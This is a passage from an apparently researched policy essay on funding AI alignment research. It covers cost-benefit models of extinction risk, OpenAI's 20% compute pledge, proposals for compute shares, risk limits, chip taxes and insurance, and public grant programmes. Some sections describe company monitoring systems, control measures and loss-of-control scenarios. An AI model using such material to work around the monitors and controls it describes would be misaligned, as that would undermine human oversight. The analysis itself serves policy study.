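These percentages are hard to reconcile with the simple calculation that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. If it counted all ten years, the best baseline amount would be zero. Spending would then be worthwhile only if a year's GDP removed at least about four-fifths of the removable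 risk.

That undermines the figures in the table, but not the case for spending more than people do now. Jones also gives a rougher estimate. Suppose that spending 1% more lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its level. The share of GDP to spend, relative to the share left for consumption, is then at least this effectiveness multiplied by the risk and by the value of a life in years of consumption:

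0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

Counting ten years of spending instead of one reduces this to 0.18%, or about $150 per American per year. That is about $50 billion a year nationally, roughly 250 times the top of the range campaigners quote for the world.

A smaller programme is much easier to justify. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion in this kind of analysis, so spending $1 billion is justified if it lowers the chance that they all die by at least one in 3.4 million. It could well do that if there is useful research left to fund, but it could also achieve nothing, or make matters worse if the work speeds up AI.

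No experiment has established how much a given amount of research lowers the risk, and assumptions about it differ enormously. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. In one of Gan's scenarios, a company moves computing power from customers to safety research, giving up about two months of normal service, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. Gan describes this result as conditional on judgements about risk, not as an estimate. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari praised Jones's boldness but stressed the "huge uncertainty" in his parameters. Jones himself has said that he can't give the exact right number (Gilson 2026). His paper makes a good case that the willingness to pay should be high, but it can't settle how much to spend, because that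 depends mostly on how effective the research is.

### What money can't quickly buy

One reader answered Lee's letter, "It is not clear to me how to buy AI safety." Lee replied that if a rival country developed swarms of drones that no known weapon could stop, a government with no proven answer would pay people to look for one rather than cut its defence budget. The reader agreed that the search should continue but said that only concrete plans can be turned into a budget.

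Lee's suggestions included better security at AI companies, expensive safety methods that companies have so far avoided, research grants, and a reserve to compensate people if governments had to shut AI systems down. Security and the reserve could use billions of dollars, but research grants are limited by a shortage of people who can direct the work. In 2023 a training programme called SERI MATS had 460 applicants and accepted about 60. The programme cost less than $1 million, so McAleese doubts that money was the obstacle. He thinks there were too few experienced researchers to act as mentors and too few people able to start such programmes.

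Suppose the field has 100 researchers who can each supervise three newcomers. It can then train 300 people at a time, which costs $60 million a year at $200,000 each. A donor who offers $600 million can't get ten times as much supervised research from the same mentors. If a quarter of the newcomers can supervise others after three years, the field will have 175 mentors, who can supervise 525 newcomers. The donor's money has helped the field grow, but slowly, and most of it is still unspent.

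Higher pay can attract experienced people to alignment and control research. Resolution offers salaries well above the norm for universities and non-profits, although it won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. Whether higher pay increases the total number of researchers in the field depends on where the recruits come from. Hiring from capability research does, but a mentor who moves from a university group to a richer non-profit may leave several students without a supervisor.

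The rapid growth in conference papers suggests that experienced people can also be found outside the specialist organisations. Hundreds of researchers elsewhere already publish on safety, and many have trained students for years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* therefore recommends helping existing researchers choose more useful topics, as well as adding to their number. This may be cheaper than building new institutions, but it requires people who know which topics are useful.

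Researchers often need a company's permission to study its frontier models in depth. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but that doesn't let them examine its weights, repeat its training or test it before release. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack in detail because OpenAI let its team in. Other researchers can work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but these usually lag behind the frontier, so the results may not carry over. Companies often give outsiders access by collaborating with them on research, which gives the companies some say over which questions outsiders can study. At the conferences, Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

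Computing power is easier to buy, and the need for it is growing. METR's computing budget was already rising quickly before its investigation at OpenAI. A small team can also spend more on computing power without hiring anyone, especially if AI agents do more of the work.

Chips may be scarce when the research matters most. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. Inside a company, research is limited by how managers divide a fixed stock of chips, and a donation does little to change that.

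The lack of an agreed measure of progress affects every other use of money. A malaria charity can estimate how many deaths it prevents per thousand dollars, but an alignment funder has no such figure. Papers are easy to count, and ETO found that safety articles receive an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. But citations show only that other researchers noticed the work, not that it made any system safer. A plan to score the conference papers for relevance to existential risk was dropped because language models seemed to judge this poorly and people sometimes contradicted one another.

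Resolution aims either to make progress towards alignment that deserves high confidence or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Both results would be valuable, and researchers should be free to report the second. But a project that fails because of poor management or a bad choice of method, for example, could also end with a report that the problem is hard, and a funder may struggle to tell the difference. To help with this, the funder could agree in advance on intermediate results, such as a theorem whose assumptions are testable on a real model, and ask outside researchers to judge them.

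Without such tests, funders tend to rely on reputation, so more money goes to the few people who are already short of time. Making part of a grant conditional, as Coefficient Giving did with $52 million of its grant to Resolution, is a sensible response to the limits on staff and computing power, because the money remains available to the organisation but can go elsewhere if it can't be used. But the published conditions concern hiring and computing needs, so they test whether Resolution can spend the money, not whether its research is working.

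## Proposals for AI companies to pay

Donors can pay researchers, but only a frontier company can give them a share of its chips, either by choice or because a government requires it. So far companies have acted almost entirely by choice.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to aligning superintelligence. This is much less than a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, because the promise covered a fixed stock and the company was growing quickly. If its computing power doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much by July 2027, and the promised amount would be only

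20% / 16 = 1.25%

of the total. The wording also left open whether the team could use a fifth of the 2023 stock throughout the four years, or would get the equivalent of one year's use spread over four, at about 5% a year.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that the team's computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

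When five US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company replied that it had always intended the 20% for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman also wrote publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving safety efforts at least 20% of its computing resources. His version no longer mentioned the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, so the amount would grow with the company. But it replaced superintelligence alignment with safety in general, which can include filtering harmful requests to a chatbot. OpenAI published no breakdown of its computing power, so outsiders could not check either version.

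Ordinary management decisions can also prevent researchers from receiving a promised share of computing power. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report from early 2026, describes how OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often received nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power. Both accounts could be true, since long-term research includes work on making language models more capable. Alignment researchers who depend on the same executives face the same difficulty, although the article is not about alignment in particular.

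A voluntary pledge also depends on leaders not changing their minds. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman defends his shifting commitments by saying he works in a field where "things change extremely quickly". That is true, but a company could use it to excuse dropping almost any promise.

### What companies moved in 2026

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Anthropic's figures for staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for users. On 30 November, when it delayed its next model, it announced that more than 100 others would follow, including some senior technical leaders.

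That is a large number for this field, since McAleese counted only about 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic in 2025. But many of the people moving will work on security, and engineers who have spent years making models more capable may need time to learn alignment research. These engineers do know how the models are trained, which few outside researchers can learn.

Staff numbers don't show how much computing power the new teams will receive. Gan cites an estimate by Anthropic, based on staff's best efforts to label their work, that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. The company treats its chips as a single pool and assesses them "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company with such records would struggle to prove that it had moved computing power to safety. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White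 House in September provides for monitoring, outside auditors and board oversight, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that the company will not bill customers for it. This figure is separate from OpenAI's old pledge, and Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it does not mean 20% of the company's chips, budget or researchers. The system covers reinforcement learning and tests with software tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra. Detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity token by token and pass anything suspicious to AI agents to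 investigate.

Suppose a company uses 30% of its computing power for work that needs monitoring, and the monitors use another 6%. If the company halves the monitored work, the monitors need only 3%. The computing power needed for monitoring therefore rises and falls with the amount of work being monitored. A research budget, however, shouldn't shrink when training slows down, because a pause is when alignment researchers could make the most use of spare chips. Monitoring may prevent serious harm, but it adds to knowledge about alignment only if researchers study what the monitors find.

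A 20% overhead is still a sacrifice. With a fixed number of chips, it reduces the monitored work a company can do to about 83% (1/1.2) of what it was, so the company also slows down a little.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left because he thought the company fixed problems only after they emerged. OpenAI's new monitoring followed the attack on Hugging Face, which supports his view. Research that takes years needs money before anything has gone wrong, which is one reason to consider legal obligations.

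### Fixed shares

An obligation to fund research can set the amount in advance, but somebody still has to decide which work counts. The proposals below differ mainly in who decides and in how easily a company could comply with work it would have done anyway.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost | Who decides what counts | How outsiders check | How a firm could relabel ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
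| A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | The company, mainly through its capability research | The company, unless a regulator defines the terms | Audits of its accounts | Count product testing or better instruction-following as safety |
| Minimum shares of computing power | The company, mainly through its capability research | The government, with auditors ruling on exceptions | Auditors with access like an employee's, and published results | Have a "customer" produce its training data |
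| Reallocation above a threshold | Teams doing the riskiest automated research | The government | Company reports and whistleblowers | Divide a project into smaller ones, or call it a new application |
| A tax on AI chips | Chip buyers, and partly chip makers and customers | A public body that awards grants | Sales records | Apply for a grant to do capability research under another name |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | The insurer, within limits set by law | The insurer's inspections | Adopt visible safeguards that lower the premium but not the risk |

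The one-third figure comes from a 2024 article in the journal Science, in which Bengio and two dozen other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan assumes that a company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research and 5% for safety research. If the proposal applied to computing power, safety research would need a third of that 55%, or about 18%, more than three times the share Gan assumes.

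A minimum share doesn't limit how much capability research a company can do. Suppose a company with Gan's split spends $10 billion a year on research, of which about $9.1 billion goes to capability. If its budget doubles and it starts to comply, it will spend $6.7 billion on safety and $13.3 billion on capability, an increase of nearly half in capability spending.

Including ethical use means work on discrimination and privacy would count, which addresses part of AlgorithmWatch's complaint about priorities. It also makes it easier for a company to relabel general improvements as safety work, the "safetywashing" that Ren and colleagues warn about.

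AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that each frontier company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and, eventually, 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. The company would have to publish the results and code from everything it ran on the transparent share, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. The proposal tries to avoid having to judge what a project is for. If a company used the transparent share for capability research, it would fund all of the work, but its rivals would benefit too.

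A company that has to publish everything may protect its best models and methods by keeping them out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to frontier systems. AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at 5%, which is small enough that little would be lost if companies wasted all of it on capability research. Auditors with full access to the records would rule on requests to keep details secret, and the government would raise the share once the arrangement was producing useful safety research. Companies could also give the computing power to outside non-profits.

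The customer share also has loopholes. A company could sell computing power to another firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data. It could also train on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both, and rely on auditors, heavy penalties and protection for whistleblowers to enforce the rules.

These minimums would slow development less than the numbers suggest. AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety research would spill over into capability, with the same effect as another 5% of computing power. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10%, a fifth of the share Gan assumes at present. If its speed varies with the square root of its computing power, as Gan also assumes, it would fall to

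√(10/50) ≈ 45%

of its previous speed. AI Futures Project itself objects that a constant share gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is worth less. It calls the proposals tentative, and its staff worked them out in about a week, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The publication rule is the more valuable idea, because it reduces the incentive to cheat instead of relying entirely on auditors to catch it.

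### Thresholds and risk limits

Some proposals would require companies to redirect resources only when danger appears. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets out IFP's plan for thresholds on automated research. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, write guidelines for managing these risks, and that companies share information about how far they have automated their research.

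The plan costs companies nothing until they cross a threshold, which should make it easier to pass into law. But it doesn't guarantee money for alignment. A company could comply by using the resources to serve more customers or develop new applications, since Fist and colleagues want faster adoption of AI as well as safer research. That would slow the riskiest work without funding any alignment research. The resources also become available only after the threshold is crossed, which is a problem for research with many dependent steps.

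AI Futures Project's preferred long-term plan is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes a permanent catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to keep the estimated risk below a maximum. It could choose the cheapest way to do this, such as improving its monitors, using a safer but less efficient design or slowing down. Relabelling a project would not help the company comply unless the assessors also lowered their estimates.

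The example limit is roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If all three operated at that limit for 17 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is an enormous risk and offers it only as an improvement on an assumed 75%. Assessors would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A company can also keep its risk low this month without working on alignment problems that will matter in three years, so even a well-run limit might leave long-term research underfunded.

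### A tax on chips, and compulsory insurance

A tax would take the choice of projects away from the companies. Jones ends his paper on how much to spend by asking whether a tax on graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, should fund safety research, but he leaves the details open. If half of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 goes on chips, a 1% tax would raise about $3.6 billion a year from those companies alone, 18 times the top of the range that campaigners quote for the whole field.

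Governments could collect such a tax fairly easily, because chips are physical goods with sales records. A company that designs its own chips would pay less than one that buys finished ones, unless the tax were on computing capacity rather than price. But the tax would be the same for chips that train frontier models as for chips that run a search engine or a hospital's image analysis, and cloud companies would probably pass some of the cost on to universities and other customers. Exempting harmless uses would be fairer, but would give companies a reason to misreport how they use their chips. The larger problem is spending the money well. The field has so few experienced mentors that a public body that suddenly had $3.6 billion a year for alignment would waste much of it unless it could save the money for later or spend it on chips.

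Compulsory insurance makes companies pay for risk instead of research. Trout argues that ordinary liability gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company is worth $300 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $3 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $30 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $3 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $10 billion removing the danger.

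If the law required $1 trillion of cover, a fair premium would be about $10 billion a year. Halving the risk would save the company $5 billion a year, giving it a reason to pay for research. Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse cover unless it adopts certain safeguards, and pay for safety research themselves.

However, insurance can make people careless because someone else pays for their accidents. It reduces risk overall only if the insurer's inspections and conditions lower risk by more than the cover raises it. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes, while others have set premiums too low in order to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout therefore recommends covering only catastrophes, since companies already lose customers or face ordinary liability for many smaller failures. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which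 its policyholders own. Members would share the cost of one another's accidents, so each would gain from telling the others how to prevent them. Trout would not let a company meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it owns itself, because the risk would stay within the company.

The arrangement works only for disasters that leave someone to make a claim and someone to pay it, which rules out human extinction. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to price from, so premiums, like the risk limits, would have to rely on expert judgement. Insurance looks better suited to large cyberattacks, such as those Amodei fears from swarms of agents, than to the loss of control that worries MIRI.

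### Who gives up the computing power

These obligations would not quickly increase the supply of chips, so giving safety research more computing power leaves less for other uses. In a working paper, Gan asks whether that computing power should come from customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, a company at "full speed" uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. It takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all intellectual work, and Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control during that time. Gan took both figures from an example by AI Futures Project, and also tried a 25% chance of losing control.

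The risk of catastrophe at each moment is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the risk from each month spent at the current level of capability, *k* is the risk from each further step up, and *S* is the safety knowledge gained so far. Adding up this risk over the whole period gives *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Half of the initial growth in *S* needs no dedicated computing power, because staff learn from the models they run. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the chips, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

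Taking the computing power from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when each new level of capability arrives. Taking it from capability research delays each level, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow first but also adds months of exposure at each level. With Gan's figures, the extra knowledge matters more than the extra exposure, so a chip taken from capability research lowers the risk about 25% more than one taken from customers.

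However, slowing research also hurts customers, who have to wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available once capability research is finished. The harm from the second wait depends on how many of those chips customers could use. The table shows how much each source lowers *H* for each unit of service that customers lose.

| Share of chips customers can use afterwards | Taking chips from customers | Taking chips from capability research |
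|---|---|---|
| 95% (all the freed chips) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (none of them) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking computing power from customers is cheaper than taking it from capability research when customers can use more than 63.5% of the chips, and more expensive when they can use less.

Gan then limits the loss to 11.5% of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, equivalent to about two months of normal service. The value of service is assumed to grow with the square root of the chips behind it, so the customers' share can fall from 45% to about 35%:

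1 − √(35.2/45) ≈ 11.5%

Safety research then gets nearly 15% of the chips, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. The chance falls to 51%, at the same cost to customers, if the company does more of the safety research early, starting with more than a third of its chips on safety and gradually returning to 5% by the halfway point in capability.

Early spending does better because knowledge reduces all the risk that comes after it is gained, so knowledge gained near the end protects very little. Customers also lose less when the company diverts a given share of its chips early, because it has fewer chips then and weaker models to run on them. Gan finds that waiting could be better only if the productivity of safety research rose more than about threefold over the period as models improved.

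Gan's other result, a fall from 25% to 14%, comes from the same plan with a lower starting risk. The plan cuts *H* by almost half in both cases, from about 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75%, and from about 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%. Readers can't use the model to decide which starting risk is right.

These are assumed scenarios from one working paper, not estimates of what would happen. Gan chose or borrowed the risk figures, used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and simulations, and checked the output himself. The model covers only one company and leaves out how rivals would react.

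The threshold also depends on assumptions that nobody can settle yet. If capability research takes more than 64% of the chips, it becomes the cheaper source regardless of how many chips customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that a company with those figures should slow capability research rather than ration its customers further. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share might be below 64%. The answer also changes if customers value extra service differently, or if the permitted loss of service rises above about 30%.

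The main scenario makes the benefits look safer than they are through two further assumptions: that all safety knowledge continues to work on stronger models, and that the danger ends when development does. Many alignment researchers doubt the first assumption, which also leaves out Ord's worry that early work may address the wrong problem. In one of Gan's tests, the danger continues after development ends, and a constant share chosen in advance, with the same limit on lost service, leaves a chance of catastrophe above 99%.

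Gan also used the model to test how much risk a regulator would add by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. The largest increase, 5.9 percentage points over the best informed choice, came from not knowing whether safety research also advanced capability. Knowing this in advance would have removed the added risk, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it. If that holds outside the model, auditors should put more effort into measuring capability spillover than into checking whether projects are labelled correctly.

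### Paying outside researchers

A company can also fund outside researchers, as OpenAI does through the Alignment Project. These researchers can study questions the company's own staff have no time for, and they have less to lose by publishing bad news. But a company that chooses the projects can avoid awkward questions, and researchers who hope for another grant may avoid them without being asked.

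According to The Irish Times, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025 and suggested that the team was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. He was an employee working on economics, but a company grant for alignment research can create the same pressure. The evidence is more systematic in medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. No comparable review exists for alignment research, where most company funding is recent.

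The usual remedy is to have companies pay for research but let others choose it. Companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their computing power, and a board without company staff could award grants lasting several years. No single company could then punish a critical result by ending a grant. It would also make sense for an independent board to allocate the computing power that AI Futures Project would let companies donate, because a company that picked its own recipients might favour the least critical ones.

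Outside researchers need access to models as well as money. A company could support an independent fund but still refuse to let its grantees examine an unreleased model, or delay a paper by claiming that it revealed trade secrets. Grant agreements should therefore guarantee access and the right to publish, and let an outside auditor decide which details to remove, much as AI Futures Project proposes for safety research within companies. Another useful safeguard, from its plan for risk assessments, is to have the same group of assessors judge every company and to weight their estimates equally, so that no company could improve its result by choosing a lenient assessor.

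Researchers' careers can also make them dependent on AI companies, and this dependence is harder to remove. An outside researcher may hope to work for the company they study, which can usually pay more than a university. Someone who leaves a company to criticise it still has the knowledge they gained there but loses access to information about later developments.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can publish uncomfortable findings with a company's cooperation. But OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and the next company to have such an incident may not invite outside investigators.

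## Proposals for governments to pay

OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily. A government could require such access by law, and could pay researchers who want neither a grant nor a job from the companies they study. Supporters of public funding value this independence. They also point out that a safety method is close to a public good, and that governments often use taxes to pay for public goods such as flood defences.

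Some of the research also produces nothing that can be sold. For example, a mathematician might spend three years proving that a whole family of oversight methods cannot work, which would save other researchers a great deal of effort.

OpenAI argues for research outside the companies on the grounds that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem itself. If so, outside research is most valuable when it doesn't share the companies' assumptions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all the methods companies favour will fail on stronger models for the same reason. More money for those methods would not help in that case, but a group of unrelated projects with a 10% chance of producing a substitute would lower the chance of having no working method from 30% to 27%.

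The case against public funding is mostly practical. A ministry has to advertise its grants, check the applicants and account for the money, and a new generation of models may appear before it has finished. Academics who can't examine unreleased models may study problems that companies have already moved past. A new minister can also cancel a programme that needs ten years.

Another objection is that companies create the risk and should, on principle, pay to reduce it. Suppose a company would have spent $50 million on a monitor that it needs before it can sell its next model. If a government pays for the monitor instead, the company saves $50 million and the public gets no extra safety. The objection is much weaker for work that no company would have funded, and governments could recover the cost through a levy on AI companies.

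### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project gives some evidence on how well a government can do this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute also joined that month. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada had backed the fund from the start.

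AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The winners work in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million fund averages £450,000 per project. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at that average would have cost about £18 million more. Some of them may have been poor, but it seems the field could have used a somewhat larger fund straight away.

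Grantees can also get computing power and advice from AISI's researchers. At the launch, CIFAR, the research organisation that manages Canada's share, advertised up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. But credits don't give grantees access to the internals of unreleased frontier models. AISI says its own staff have priority access to the best models, but the people it funds may not.

The projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography, among other fields. Three of them show how varied the work is:

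- LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and training discourages the checker from pursuing aims of its own.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is whether designers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and what it forgets.
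- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach, and steer it towards a safer one.

The Stanford project addresses MIRI's worry that many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. It will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, so public funding does not remove the problem of capability spillover.

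### Whether donors choose the projects

AISI selected the projects in two stages. Applicants first submitted a short outline, which reviewers judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigned to help them. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the proposals.

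That rule protects the panel from experts who have grown attached to a proposal, but it does not exclude the donors. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. OpenAI states that its money does not influence the selection, which is easy to believe because its grant went to proposals that experts had already vetted. Anthropic and Amazon, however, were backers before the selection began. This does not show that a donor favoured or blocked a project, but a clearly independent fund would not let companies score proposals.

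A similar question applies to the fund's advisers, who include Bengio, whose organisation won a grant, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is not the same as choosing grants. A published rule on conflicts of interest would remove most of the doubt.

### How fast it moved, and what came next

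Almost seven months passed between the fund's launch and the announcement of its awards. The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed reviewers one week to sort the outlines and set a deadline of 19 November 2025 for decisions, but ministers did not announce the grants until 20 February 2026. Coefficient Giving agreed its much larger grant to Resolution in six weeks, though it had only one applicant to consider. The British fund also normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and a new non-profit is less able to wait for the money than a university.

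In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government promised a second funding round for the summer. By August applications were still closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had planned to hire a student with second-round money would have had to find other funding. Such gaps matter for research with many steps that depend on one another, because a grant that ends halfway through may leave little that anyone can use.

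It is too early to judge the fund by its results. Grantees do not have to send AISI a final report until their projects end, and the awards are less than ten months old.

### Programmes in other countries

Few governments spend much on alignment itself. The table compares the British fund with other public programmes that are at least close to it.

| Programme | Aim | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
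| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | Alignment and control research | Over £27 million | First round awarded, closed to applications |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | Mathematical proof that software and control systems are safe | £59 million | Runs until the end of 2027 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR | Mainly current and emerging risks, with some alignment | C$27 million | Has awarded grants since 2025 |
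| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US National Science Foundation) | Machine-learning systems with strong evidence of safety | $20 million planned | Last planned deadline was in January 2024 |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (US) | Testing frontier models | $10 million a year | No permanent leader, no longer publishes its research |
| AI Office tender (European Union) | Technical help in assessing dangerous models | About €9 million | Opened for bids in 2025 |

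*Safeguarded AI*, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest of these and has changed the most. ARIA is a public body that funds risky research and gives its programme directors a lot of freedom. ARIA originally wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", which would let the system act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. It hoped a successful demonstration would persuade countries to require gatekeepers for all powerful AI.

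In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition for a team that would have trained specialised models for this purpose. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs, according to *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised plan by its new director, Ammann. Ammann also considered international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

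With these tools, people would specify what a program must and must not do. AI agents would write the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, trusted checker would verify the proof. The approach is useful for control because nobody has to trust the agents. A proof also covers every case the specification describes, rather than only the cases somebody tested. But people still have to get the specification right, and nobody knows how to write one that means "this model has the goals we intended". The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, sought teams to build and verify critical components and other teams to attack them.

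ARIA's leaders stopped the competition after a few conversations, shortly before applications closed, which shows that public bodies can move quickly if their rules allow it. The change moved public money from trying to govern powerful AI to protecting society from its effects. That may be a better use of £59 million, but it is less directly about alignment. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use the free tools to train their next models, because a proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. Those models would write more reliable code and would probably be more capable too.

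Canada's programme has spread its money thinly. The federal government gave CIFAR C$27 million to run it. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the programme would start with current and emerging risks and leave longer-term existential risk aside. CIFAR gave C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR later announced just over C$1 million for eight projects in the social sciences and humanities.

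Canada's clearest support for alignment is the C$1 million it put into the British-led fund. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that will each receive up to C$165,000 a year. At the full rate, they would use up the money in about 18 months. Joining the fund was sensible for a country with few specialists, because Canada did not have to build its own system for judging alignment proposals.

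The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university science, ran its safety programme with Open Philanthropy and announced $10.9 million in first-round grants in 2023. The programme asked researchers for machine-learning systems that they could show, with high confidence, to be safe, so it was open to work on robots and other systems far from AGI. The European Union's tender pays contractors to help the AI Office, which enforces the Union's AI law, assess risks that include loss of control. Better assessments could reveal the need for alignment research, but the tender doesn't fund that research.

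### The American centre and the White House Accord

The American testing centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how exposed this work is to politics. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to move three senior officials there. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) later said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

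The American centre's budget is about $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. The American budget could pay for the computing credits for about 25 investigations like METR's, with nothing left for staff. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more.

In September 2026 the Trump administration instead relied on the companies to supervise themselves. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

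1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
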